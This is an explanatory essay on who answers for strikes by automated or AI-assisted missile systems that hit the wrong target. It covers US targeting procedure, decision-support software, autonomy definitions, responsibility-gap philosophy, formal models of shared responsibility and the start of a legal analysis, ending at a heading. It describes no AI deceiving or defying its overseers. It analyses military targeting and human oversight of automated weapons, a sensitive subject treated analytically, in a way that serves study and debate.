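# Accountability when automated or AI-assisted missile systems strike the wrong target

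## How a long-range strike is decided, and what accountability means for it

A long-range strike is an attack with a missile, rocket or artillery on a target that the people firing usually cannot see directly. They rely on records of what is at a location or on sensors that detect what is moving there, and software now plays a part in both. It can search images for military equipment, propose and rank targets, match a weapon to each and, in some missiles, select the object to hit after launch. Sometimes that object turns out to be a school, an airliner or a fishing boat. Accountability for such a strike means that some person or body has to answer for it by explaining it, being punished or paying compensation. An accountability gap exists when nobody has to do so, in law or in practice.

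Many people contribute to a strike before it lands, and most of them rely on information that someone else recorded. The fullest public description of the process is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the US armed services. The Pentagon revised the manual in September 2024 and April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest open to the public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report of June 2026. Other countries' armed forces divide the work differently, but they all have to follow much the same steps.

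### One strike in order

Suppose US analysts believe a walled compound is the barracks of an enemy missile unit, and their commander intends to destroy it with a cruise missile.

Long before any fighting, the regional command keeps a target list, a database of places and objects it may one day attack. An analyst nominates the compound and opens an electronic target folder for it, with linked pages of intelligence, legal notes and planning data. In an example from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, the folder has to show that a building is an insurgent group's weapons cache and not a general store.

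These records can go out of date. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an instruction on how to develop targets, the digital outline of a facility carries the date of the latest intelligence behind it, a confidence level (confirmed, probable or possible) and codes for the analyst who made it and the colleague who checked it. Only the organisation that created the outline may change or delete it. Anyone else who notices that the barracks is now used for something else can request a change. The instruction recommends rechecking each outline every five years, but the regional commands set their own interval, so a record could satisfy the rules and still be four years out of date. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that an outdated intelligence map most likely caused the US cruise-missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

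Target vetting ought to catch this. Before a strike, somebody confirms that the intelligence behind the listed target is accurate and current. The 2018 manual defines vetting more narrowly and makes it optional. A commander asks the intelligence agencies to confirm what a place is used for when the risk of a wrong description seems high, or when the place may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs argue against vetting every target because it would overload the agencies and draw analysts away from the riskiest cases. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander. It is meant to clarify the uncertainty, not "to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

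A board then validates the target by checking it against the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The board checks whether a barracks is a lawful target, and largely assumes that the compound is a barracks. A separate no-strike list protects schools, hospitals, religious sites and embassies, but only those that somebody has entered on it.

Next, specialists calculate which type of weapon, and how many, would do the intended damage. A certified analyst measures the aimpoint, the exact three-dimensional position the weapon should hit. Other trained staff estimate the harm to civilians, and if the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. This estimate also depends heavily on the target's record. If the record lists a school as a barracks, the estimate is unlikely to count the pupils.

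The commander of the whole force approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list on which the compound is one entry. The planners receive a condensed brief of each folder at this stage, but under the manual the intelligence agencies can raise concerns again, especially if much time has passed since validation. Orders then go to the units.

At the launching unit, planners turn the aimpoint into a mission by loading the missile with the coordinates and a route of waypoints around hills and air defences. Staff should also confirm that the target is where the folder puts it and that it still matters, but the Joint Chiefs say that for targets planned in advance these steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions". After launch, the guidance computer keeps the missile on its route using satellite navigation and motion sensors. Some types also compare the ground below with a stored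 map or image to check the missile's position, but nothing on board checks whether the building is a barracks. A controller can redirect some newer cruise missiles in flight through a data link, so a person who learned of the mistake in time could still act, but other missiles cannot be recalled. A missile with a homing seeker, a sensor with software that picks out and follows an object, goes through one more step before impact.

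After a strike, analysts first check whether the weapon hit and roughly estimate the physical damage. Fuller assessments then cover the enemy's losses, the weapon's performance and harm to civilians. If analysts confirm a miss, the commander may authorise another attack. If the missile hit the building it was aimed at, they will count the strike as a success at the first check, even if that building was wrongly identified.

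The process above is for planned targets, which staff may have worked on for months. When a target appears unexpectedly, the force uses a shorter version (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), typically within the current 24-hour period. The same standards apply in principle, but according to the manual, the force may know such a target in less detail before it fires.

### Where software comes in

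A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets while a person formally decides. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, is used in nearly every step above. According to Klare, it merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Since it was combined with Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024, commanders have been able to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The system also identifies the unit best placed to strike, proposes munitions and directions of attack, and reviews damage reports after the strike to produce new lists, all within minutes. A commander can select the target and the means of attacking it by clicking on a screen.

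The attraction of AI-assisted targeting is speed. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran, or about 340 a day. Officers supposedly review each target, but Klare reports that many analysts worry the time for a review shrinks as the pace rises. Software might also catch errors that tired people miss. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope it will automatically check target records against public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review.

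### Four arrangements

"AI-assisted strike" can mean several different things, and the mistake enters at a different place in each.

The cruise missile in the example flies to fixed coordinates, so its target is decided entirely before launch, by people or by software whose output people accepted.

An anti-ship missile usually works differently because ships move. The crew fires towards the ship's expected position. Near that position, the missile's homing seeker, which may use radar or infrared, switches on, searches an area and follows an object whose signal fits its settings. Even if the crew has correctly identified a warship, the seeker may lock on to a fishing boat beside it.

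Unlike a long-range strike, air defence begins with an approaching object, which the battery may have seconds or minutes to classify. There is no target folder or board to consult. Radar measures the object's speed, height and heading, the battery may query its transponder, and software assigns it to a class such as friendly aircraft or hostile missile. Depending on the mode, the software then either recommends firing or fires. According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, Israel's Iron Dome launches an interceptor or recommends a launch when a rocket's computed path threatens a protected area. People define beforehand what counts as a threat.

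A decision-support system proposes a target but does not fire a weapon. A person accepts the target, and the weapon used may belong to any of the other arrangements. A single strike can therefore combine a target that software proposed with a missile that flies to its coordinates without checking what is there.

Artillery units use similar software. A program scans drone video and marks what looks like a howitzer, with a position and often a confidence score. An operator accepts or rejects the mark. The accepted position goes over a network to a fire-control program, which finds a battery within range that has suitable ammunition and computes the direction and elevation of the guns. The gun crew receives these settings, not the video. If the marked object is actually a farm vehicle, the operator is probably the last person who can notice the mistake, unless the drone stays overhead to watch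 where the shells fall.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous, and the loop

Much of the debate uses definitions from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, the intermediate class, can carry out the whole attack while a person watches and can intervene. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive's 2023 revision kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon. The White House ordered another review in June 2026.

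Applied to the four arrangements, the definitions give roughly this:

| Arrangement | What settles the object hit | US category | Last chance for a person to stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flown to fixed coordinates | The target record and the aimpoint | Semi-autonomous at most | Before launch, or in flight if the missile has a data link |
| Missile with a homing seeker | The crew's choice, then the seeker's match | Semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target or group; otherwise autonomous | Usually launch |
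| Air-defence battery in automatic mode | Classification software, under rules that people set | Operator-supervised autonomous | The moments between classification and firing |
| Decision-support system | A person, on the software's proposal | None | Any later step of the strike |

Seekers are hard to classify. Their category depends on what the operator selected, regardless of what the seeker later finds. The Pentagon's examples of a "specific target group" include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at such a formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's text doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks and still count as semi-autonomous, or whether the commander who approved the original target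 is accountable if the swarm breaks the law.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) classifies cruise missiles, drifting mines and torpedoes as early autonomous weapons because they strike without human input in real time. Under the US wording, a missile sent to fixed coordinates would not count as autonomous because it does not select its target. Two people can therefore agree on every fact of a strike on a school and still disagree about whether the weapon was autonomous.

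The other common set of terms describes a person's place in the decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each target or group of targets before the weapon attacks. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless the person supervising it intervenes. With the human out of the loop, it attacks without anyone supervising or able to intervene. These terms describe how a weapon is used at least as much as the weapon itself. Just Security reports that the company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target.

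"On the loop" is an especially broad term. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* sets out proposals for what a supervisor must be able to do, ranging from cancelling or suspending an attack to controlling the weapon at all times. The number of drones also matters. According to the Jerusalem Post article, a soldier who approves each strike by five drones is clearly in control, but with fifty or a hundred drones the role becomes more symbolic than real.

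The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy before the 2023 revision, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The April 2026 targeting manual uses it to describe current practice and forecasts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about the change, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even if that is true, it may offer little protection to the school in the example, because the loop phrases concern who starts the attack and leave open whether anyone rechecked the record.

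### A wrong target and a missed one

Misidentification means taking a person or object for a lawful target when it is not one. In a technical miss, the force identifies the target correctly, but the missile strays from its aimpoint, for example because a fin fails or an enemy jams the satellite signal. A mistyped coordinate falls between the two, since everyone had the right building in mind and the missile flew where the crew sent it. A missile may also destroy the barracks it was meant to hit and kill people in the house next door. Neither failure has occurred in that case, and the dispute is over whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

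Official language can blur the distinction between a miss and a misidentification. The 2012 US directive is meant to limit "unintended engagements", and its list of causes, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, failures in human-machine interaction, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attack. Some of these would cause a miss and others a misidentification, while a coding error could cause either.

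For a missile flown to coordinates, investigators can often tell which failure occurred by comparing the crater with the ordered aimpoint. If the two coincide, the error happened before launch. The comparison is less useful for a missile with a homing seeker, which has no fixed aimpoint in the last stage of flight. The seeker's data would show which failure occurred, but the explosion usually destroys that data unless the missile transmitted it first.

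### What it means to answer for a strike

If the compound was a school, an analyst had overlooked newer images, and the commander did not ask for vetting, several separate consequences could follow.

People may blame the analyst or the commander. Moral blame is a judgement that somebody deserves reproach, and it normally supposes that the person could have known better and acted otherwise. Some philosophers claim that nobody deserves the blame for certain machine-caused harms, which they call a responsibility gap. A person can also deserve blame without being accountable, because they may never have to answer to anyone.

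Criminal liability requires a court, an individual defendant and, as the Lieber Institute puts it, proof of a guilty act and a guilty mind. Overlooking an image may well not meet that standard. A superior can also be liable under command responsibility for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed one.

An armed force can discipline an officer for carelessness that falls short of a crime. It can reprimand, demote or reassign the officer, often without publishing the result.

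Under state responsibility, a country whose forces break international law owes reparation whether or not any individual soldier is guilty. A court may order compensation, or the state may pay voluntarily without admitting fault. Families who sue often face the rule that shields states from foreign courts, and the Lieber Institute adds that the evidence they need may be classified. Even a finding of fault may not lead to payment.

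In military documents, "responsible" usually means none of these. NDTV reports that the 2026 targeting manual makes commanders responsible for respecting the law of war whatever automated tool they use. This assigns a duty in advance but does not determine who will investigate a breach or what will happen to the commander afterwards.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Investigations of real strikes provide the most direct evidence about a case. Outsiders can often use satellite images, fragments and witnesses to establish what the missile hit and when the building stopped being a barracks. The details that would show where in the military the error occurred, such as the date on the outline, the analyst's code or whether a commander requested vetting, tend to be in classified files. Military investigators can read those files but may publish only their conclusion. Even a complete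 investigation covers only one strike, so it cannot show how often such errors happen.

Error rates have to come from tests and experiments. Tests of recognition software measure the share of objects it mislabels in a given set of images, but that share can change considerably with weather, camouflage or terrain. Experiments on people can isolate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but nobody's life is at stake in them, and they usually don't reproduce the fatigue of a real operations room. Surveys record whom respondents would blame, but this is poor evidence of who deserves blame.

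Philosophers can show that nobody deserves blame if certain things are true of a machine and its crew, but argument alone cannot establish that those things are true of any particular missile. Lawyers can identify who would be liable on stated facts, but prosecutors and governments decide whether to bring a case. Treaties, directives and manuals are good evidence of what states have promised or ordered. Finding out whether their forces complied requires investigating each strike.

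## Philosophical arguments: can a machine's mistake leave nobody to blame?

Suppose a frigate fires an anti-ship missile at an enemy corvette beyond the horizon. The crew have identified the corvette correctly, and the missile works as its makers intended. Near the corvette, the missile's seeker detects two vessels and follows the wrong one, a fishing boat, killing the six people aboard. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps think the deaths may be nobody's fault, however much an inquiry finds out.

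The idea that a machine's mistake can leave nobody to blame comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about learning machines in general, whose examples include lifts and a robot dog. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applied the idea to weapons and concluded that armies should not use any that truly choose their own targets.

### The argument

According to Matthias, a person can be blamed for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely among alternatives in light of those facts. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets both conditions. The manufacturer states what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. If a candle burns down a house, we blame the person who lit it, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes, because no user expects that.

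Occasionally nobody has enough control over a machine to be blamed for its mistake. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. He then supposes that the rover steers itself and learns. It films the ground it crosses, stores each image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose a route. If this rover falls into a hole, the technician gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the decision depended on data the rover collected on Mars. The fall may not be due to a defect, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that people have too little control over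 a growing class of machine actions to deserve the blame for them.

Sparrow adds a moral premise about war. The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The programmers of a weapon that chooses its own targets can neither predict nor control its choices.
3. The commander who launches the weapon does not control its choices either.
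4. The machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths it causes.

Premises 1 to 4 imply the gap, and premise 5 makes it a reason not to use the weapon. Sparrow defends premise 5 as a matter of respect. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes such accidents typical.

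Sparrow's own test case differs greatly from the fishing boat case. An aircraft run by artificial intelligence bombs soldiers it knows are surrendering, and it has reasons for doing so, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error. The missile hits the fishing boat only because of a targeting error, so each premise needs testing again on that case.

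### The programmers

If the seeker's software was fixed before launch, the programmers have a weaker excuse than in the Mars case, because the missile learned nothing at sea and every setting that led it to the fishing boat came from its makers.

They may still have been unable to foresee this particular mistake. If the software is a neural network, engineers trained it on examples instead of writing explicit rules for telling a corvette from a trawler. Matthias describes such networks as black boxes because engineers can feed in test patterns and observe the output, but cannot read off what the network has stored or what it lacks. So the makers probably could not have predicted that the seeker would misidentify this boat, but they could have discovered through testing that it misidentifies one boat in fifty. Much of the dispute is about whether knowing that rate is enough for blame.

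Sparrow agrees that careless programmers are to blame, but he gives careful ones two possible defences. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, or the weapon may be so autonomous that they are no more responsible for its actions than parents are for those of their grown-up children. A warning shifts responsibility to the navy that fired the missile anyway, so only the autonomy defence could leave nobody to blame. That defence does not apply to a seeker with fixed software.

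Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, judge carelessness by an engineering idea, the tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be given its cost, its value and who suffers if it fails. When a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector as well. When a 7-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is to blame. For a missile, the makers would have to build the seeker to the required standard, public authorities would have to set that standard and test for it, and commanders would have to fire only in the conditions it covers. If the authorities had approved the seeker for open sea and the frigate's commander fired the missile into a fishing ground, the commander would be to blame.

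Simpson and Müller say that nobody is to blame if a once-in-300-years flood brings down a bridge that was properly built and inspected. They therefore also accept a responsibility gap, for rare failures of a weapon that meets its standard.

### The commander

The obvious person to blame is the officer who ordered the launch. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and remains responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow thinks the same rule may apply to a weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that its behaviour is somewhat unpredictable. He puts the weapons of 2007 in this class, including the SLAM-ER, a Boeing cruise missile able to choose a target once it reached its area of operations. On his account, the captain of the frigate is therefore in the same position as the artillery officer, and the fishing boat is not a case where nobody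 is to blame.

Sparrow expects the comparison to fail for later weapons. Armies buy "smart" weapons because they are supposed to be more reliable than "dumb" ones, so it would be odd to treat a smart weapon's choices as a kind of scatter. If the weapon really selects its targets, the commander's orders influence what it does but do not determine it, so punishing the commander would be unfair. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to fully control but too immature to bear responsibility themselves.

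Simpson and Müller think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that he is responsible for the killings those children carried out. They grant that there can be nobody fully responsible for a child's crime if the parents could not have foreseen it. Arming a child is different, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it. A commander who deploys a machine that cannot reliably tell a trawler from a corvette would be negligent for the same reason.

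This reply is most convincing when the weapon is unreliable. Kony knew that unjust killings were likely, but a captain who fires a well-tested missile into waters he has good reason to think are empty of civilians knows only that a mistake is possible. If accepting that small risk makes him blameworthy, then every officer who fires a weapon is to blame for bad luck. If it doesn't, nobody may be to blame for the fishermen's deaths.

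In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders do have control, even though they don't steer the weapon, because they decide whether to launch it and it harms nobody unless launched. A defender of the responsibility gap can answer that the captain controlled whether a missile flew but not which boat it hit. Both descriptions are true, and the disagreement is about which one matters for blame. The formal work discussed below makes this disagreement easier to see.

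### The machine

Sparrow's premise that the machine itself cannot be blamed looks the safest of the five. He argues that blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or send electric shocks through its sensors, but this would be meaningless unless people could see the robot's suffering as real. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would no longer save anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The missile could not be punished in any case, because it was destroyed when it hit the boat.

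This premise is hard to combine with the one about the commander, because the weapon must be enough of an agent to take the decision out of the commander's hands but too little of one to bear the blame. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as resting on an incoherent assumption. Sparrow argues that children already occupy this middle ground, which makes it at least possible. A homing seeker, however, doesn't occupy it. Simpson and Müller suggest that a system reaches the middle ground when it can decide on its own ends. A seeker compares signals with settings that other people chose, so it relieves none of those people of responsibility.

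### Tolerating some blameless mistakes

Suppose nobody is to blame for a mistaken strike because the captain took every reasonable care and the seeker met its standard. Simpson and Müller deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. They care more about whether it spreads risk fairly. They require a force that includes autonomous weapons to impose a lower risk of unjust death on civilians in the enemy country than an all-human force would, and to keep that risk as low as the technology allows. On their view, if a weapon satisfies both conditions, its remaining errors wrong nobody in a way that calls for blame.

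Simpson and Müller consider how a policy distributes risk as well as how many deaths it is likely to cause. In a case they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 deaths are likely. One policy would halve everyone's risk, leaving about 20 likely deaths. Another would leave only about 11, but would raise the risk for one million of those people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy because it endangers some people for the benefit of the rest. They think autonomous weapons can avoid this objection by making civilians safer too, even if the soldiers who stay at home gain more.

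When the test is applied to missiles, r1 and r2 are the risks from military operations as a whole, not the risks per shot. If an older missile hits a civilian vessel once in 200 shots and a new one once in 1,000, the new missile is five times safer per shot. But if it is cheap enough that the navy fires 2,000 of them where it would have fired 200 of the old ones, the expected number of civilian vessels hit rises from one to two. A weapon can therefore make fewer mistakes per attack than people do and still fail the test because it makes attacks easier. Applying the test also requires error rates for the human force, and Simpson and Müller leave open which risk would be lower.

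Sparrow's point about respect remains, because the relatives of the fishermen may not care that the average risk fell. Simpson and Müller reply that what people find disrespectful is partly a matter of convention, and that familiarity will make killing by robot seem no more disrespectful than killing by artillery. Even if this prediction about attitudes comes true, the relatives are still owed an explanation. But neither an explanation nor compensation requires that someone be to blame. Simpson and Müller allow that a company may be justified in selling a useful drug and still owe compensation to the few patients it harms. A navy could likewise explain the strike and compensate the families, and there would then be accountability for a death that was nobody's fault.

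### Nobody to blame, or several people

Some critics think a supposed responsibility gap is often only shared responsibility, which people overlook because they are looking for a single culprit. Schulzke makes this kind of reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, addressing the problem within the military chain of command. The philosopher Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

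Judging such replies requires distinguishing a gap, where nobody is to blame, from diffusion, where several people are to blame and each can point to the others. The two may look the same after a strike, since in both cases nobody may end up answering for it. But when blame is diffuse, several officers could justly be disciplined, while in a true gap any punishment would be undeserved.

Recent work on collective decisions defines both "responsibility gap" and "diffusion of responsibility" precisely. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) calls a person responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. Where people lack information, they must also have known how to prevent it. In the paper's example, Alice hides which of two straws is short, and Bob draws the short one. He could have drawn the long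 one, but he did not know which it was, so it would be unreasonable to hold him responsible. A gap is an outcome for which nobody is responsible in this sense. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines diffusion as at least two people being responsible for the same outcome.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, write the definition as a formula for people who act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Let γ be the condition that ought to hold, and vᵢ the choice of person i out of n. Person i is responsible if γ turned out false although, given the earlier choices,

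∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

was true. In words, there was some choice open to person i that would have secured γ whatever the later people chose.

A nuclear launch shows how one procedure can produce both problems. To launch American Minuteman II missiles, the President had to give the order and two officers had to turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible (diffusion), because each could have stopped the launch alone. If the President withholds an order to retaliate, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because the President could not have guaranteed a launch. Either officer might have refused to turn the key.

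### An analyst, a reviewer and a commander

The barracks that has become a school is a good test case. An analyst proposes the compound as a target, a reviewer checks the folder, and a commander decides whether to strike. Any of the three can stop the strike unless stated otherwise. All three approve it, and the missile destroys the school.

Whether the three are responsible depends largely on how one describes the outcome they should have prevented. If it is "the missile hits a school", all three are responsible whatever else they knew, because each knew that cancelling the strike would keep the missile from hitting anything. This is close to Himmelreich's reply, and it leaves no responsibility gap for any strike that a person could have cancelled. But it also means that people could be sure of avoiding responsibility only by cancelling every strike.

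The alternative is to describe the outcome as a wrong decision, which means either hitting a school or sparing a barracks that the force had good reason to attack. Someone who can't tell which building it is has no action that is sure to be right, and is in Bob's position with the straws. On this description the result depends on what each person knows. (The paper on diffusion assumes that everyone knows all the earlier moves. The table applies the requirement of knowledge to diffusion as well.)

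| What the three know and can do | Who had an action they knew would prevent the mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All have seen a recent image of pupils in the yard | All three | Diffusion |
| Only the analyst has seen it, and the folder still reads "barracks, confirmed" | The analyst | One person responsible |
| Nobody has seen a recent image, and none exists | Nobody | Gap |
| Nobody has seen one, but the reviewer and the commander can each order a reliable new check | The reviewer and the commander | Diffusion |
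| Only the analyst has seen the image but can merely advise; the commander can cancel but receives a brief that omits it | Nobody | Gap |

In the fourth row, neither the reviewer nor the commander knows that the building is a school, but both know how to find out and what to do with the answer. In this model, ignorance excuses people only if they could not have corrected it.

In the last row, which involves no machine, the analyst has the knowledge and the commander has the authority, but nobody has both. This could easily happen in a real force under the 2018 US manual, where vetting is only advisory and planners work from condensed briefs. Software can make the problem worse by proposing the compound as a target without showing which image it relied on or how old that image was. It can also help by warning someone with the authority to cancel the strike that the image is old.

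Naumov and Tao prove that when a decision is yes-or-no and everyone knows the earlier moves, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that however events unfold, at some point some person can single-handedly settle the decision either way. When people have incomplete information, a procedure still avoids gaps if that person also knows how to bring about each outcome, though some procedures avoid gaps without meeting this condition. The simplest way for a targeting cell to meet it is to give one officer the full evidence and the final say.

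Each additional reviewer who sees the evidence and can cancel makes a wrong strike less likely, but if it happens anyway, one more person shares the blame. Reordering the steps won't necessarily help. Jiang and Naumov show that if two people could each have prevented the outcome when everyone acted at once, making them act in turn cannot remove this diffusion of responsibility. They also prove that checking a procedure for responsibility gaps or diffusion is computationally hard in general (Π₃-complete and Π₂-complete, respectively). A targeting process with dozens of steps might therefore be hard to check, although one with three people who each have a veto is easy to check by hand.

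The formal definition is narrower than ordinary blame. If the analyst in the last row keeps quiet about the pupils, most people would blame the analyst, even though a warning might have changed nothing. Jiang and Naumov discuss a similar case, in which a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. Both refuse, and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent. Neither could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible by their definition. They note that one could argue both are responsible in another sense, because each took a step that ensured his death.

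The definition also tends to exclude the senior people who shape the process. Whoever allowed target records to go unchecked for five years, or set a pace of hundreds of targets a day, probably made mistakes more likely. But more frequent checks or a slower pace would not have guaranteed that this school survived, so by the formal test these people are not responsible for the strike. Simpson and Müller's tolerance level fits them better because it concerns how often a system may fail. Under that approach, a strike can be the fault of those who accepted an avoidable error rate, even if there seems to be a responsibility gap when one examines only the people who handled it.

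### The moral crumple zone

A common proposal for closing the gap is to have a person approve every attack. Sparrow thinks this would avoid his dilemma for a while, but that faster combat and enemy attacks on communication links would push armies to drop the requirement. He also doubts that human approval would settle who is responsible, even while it was required. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar data and displays icons showing which aircraft are probably hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but depends on the icons. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong.

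In practice, people may blame the nearest human operator of an automated system even when the operator had little control over what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator may take the blame and so protect the system and the organisations behind it.

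The artillery operator who accepts or rejects marks on a drone video is exposed to blame. Suppose the program marks a farm vehicle as a howitzer with high confidence, the picture is blurred, and the operator has ten seconds to decide. The log will show who clicked "accept", but it may not show who set the ten-second limit or approved the program for use with blurred video. The operator could have rejected the mark but had no way of knowing that this was right. The same is true of all three people in the third row of the table. Punishing the operator would make it look as if someone had answered for the strike, and the people who set the conditions might never have to.

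The officer in Sparrow's argument faces a similar risk at a higher rank, since armies may punish commanders for choices that a machine made. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, would make this fair by consent. Somebody would accept a prestigious post on the condition of answering for whatever the machines do, and that agreement would be their only link to the machines' actions. This would guarantee that there is a person to punish or to demand an explanation from. It is more doubtful that a promise can make someone deserve blame for an act they neither chose nor foresaw. The arrangement would at least protect the operator with the drone video, who never agreed to take the blame.

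Others expect leaders to be blamed even without any agreement. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, an opinion essay of March 2026, imagines that he had believed the system and a nuclear war had followed. It argues that historians would have blamed the strategists and leaders behind the doctrine of retaliation, not Petrov or the satellites. Those strategists and leaders may well have deserved the blame. But the doctrine's role would have been obvious after a nuclear war, whereas after the loss of one fishing boat the easiest facts to establish are who was on duty and who pressed the button.

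## Legal analysis: when a mistaken strike makes a person, a state or a manufacturer liable

To convict someone over a mistaken strike, a prosecutor has to prove who launched the missile, which rule that person broke and, for a war crime, what the person knew and intended. A state may owe compensation without proof of anyone's guilt. A defect in the product may not be enough to make its manufacturer liable.

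In a variation on the earlier test case, a decision-support system proposes the walled compound, which is a school, as a target. The system classifies it as a barracks, with a confidence score of 90 per cent. The officer who approves targets accepts the proposal within seconds, without opening the folder, which contains a recent image of children in the yard. A cruise missile then destroys the school.

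### The duties behind a strike

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but supports many of its provisions because they match long-standing US practice or customary law (Miller 2021, *Command Responsibility*).

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A working school is neither, but lawyers disagree about whether attacking one by honest mistake breaks the rule. Some say it does, whatever the attackers believed. Others say it does only if the attackers had no reasonable grounds to believe the school was a military objective. The disagreement matters little in a criminal trial, where the officer's state of mind is an issue anyway, but it can decide whether the state has to pay compensation.

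The Protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and that a school or a house is not in military use. The Pentagon adopted its own version of this presumption in the July 2023 revision of its law of war manual. The Protocol doesn't say how much doubt is enough. Britain declared on ratification that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the attacker has assessed the information. It is unclear whether a score of 90 per cent leaves substantial doubt. The officer in the example may have felt no doubt, because the system had already labelled the building a barracks.

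The duty to take precautions in attack fits the example better. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Opening the folder would have taken a minute, so the officer almost certainly broke this duty. The case against the officer would be weaker if the software had hidden the image, or if superiors had demanded hundreds of approvals a day. The people who set up the process might then have broken the duty instead.

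Years before any strike, Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The homing seeker of an anti-ship missile clearly needs this legal review. Lawyers dispute whether software that only proposes targets needs it, because they disagree about whether such software is a means or method of warfare.

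Even a conscientious reviewer has no agreed error rate at which a weapon counts as inherently indiscriminate. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether being wrong 50 or 70 per cent of the time would be enough, and finds wide disagreement. States also conduct these reviews themselves and seldom publish them, so victims' families would find it hard to show that a reviewer had overlooked a known defect.

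### What makes it a war crime

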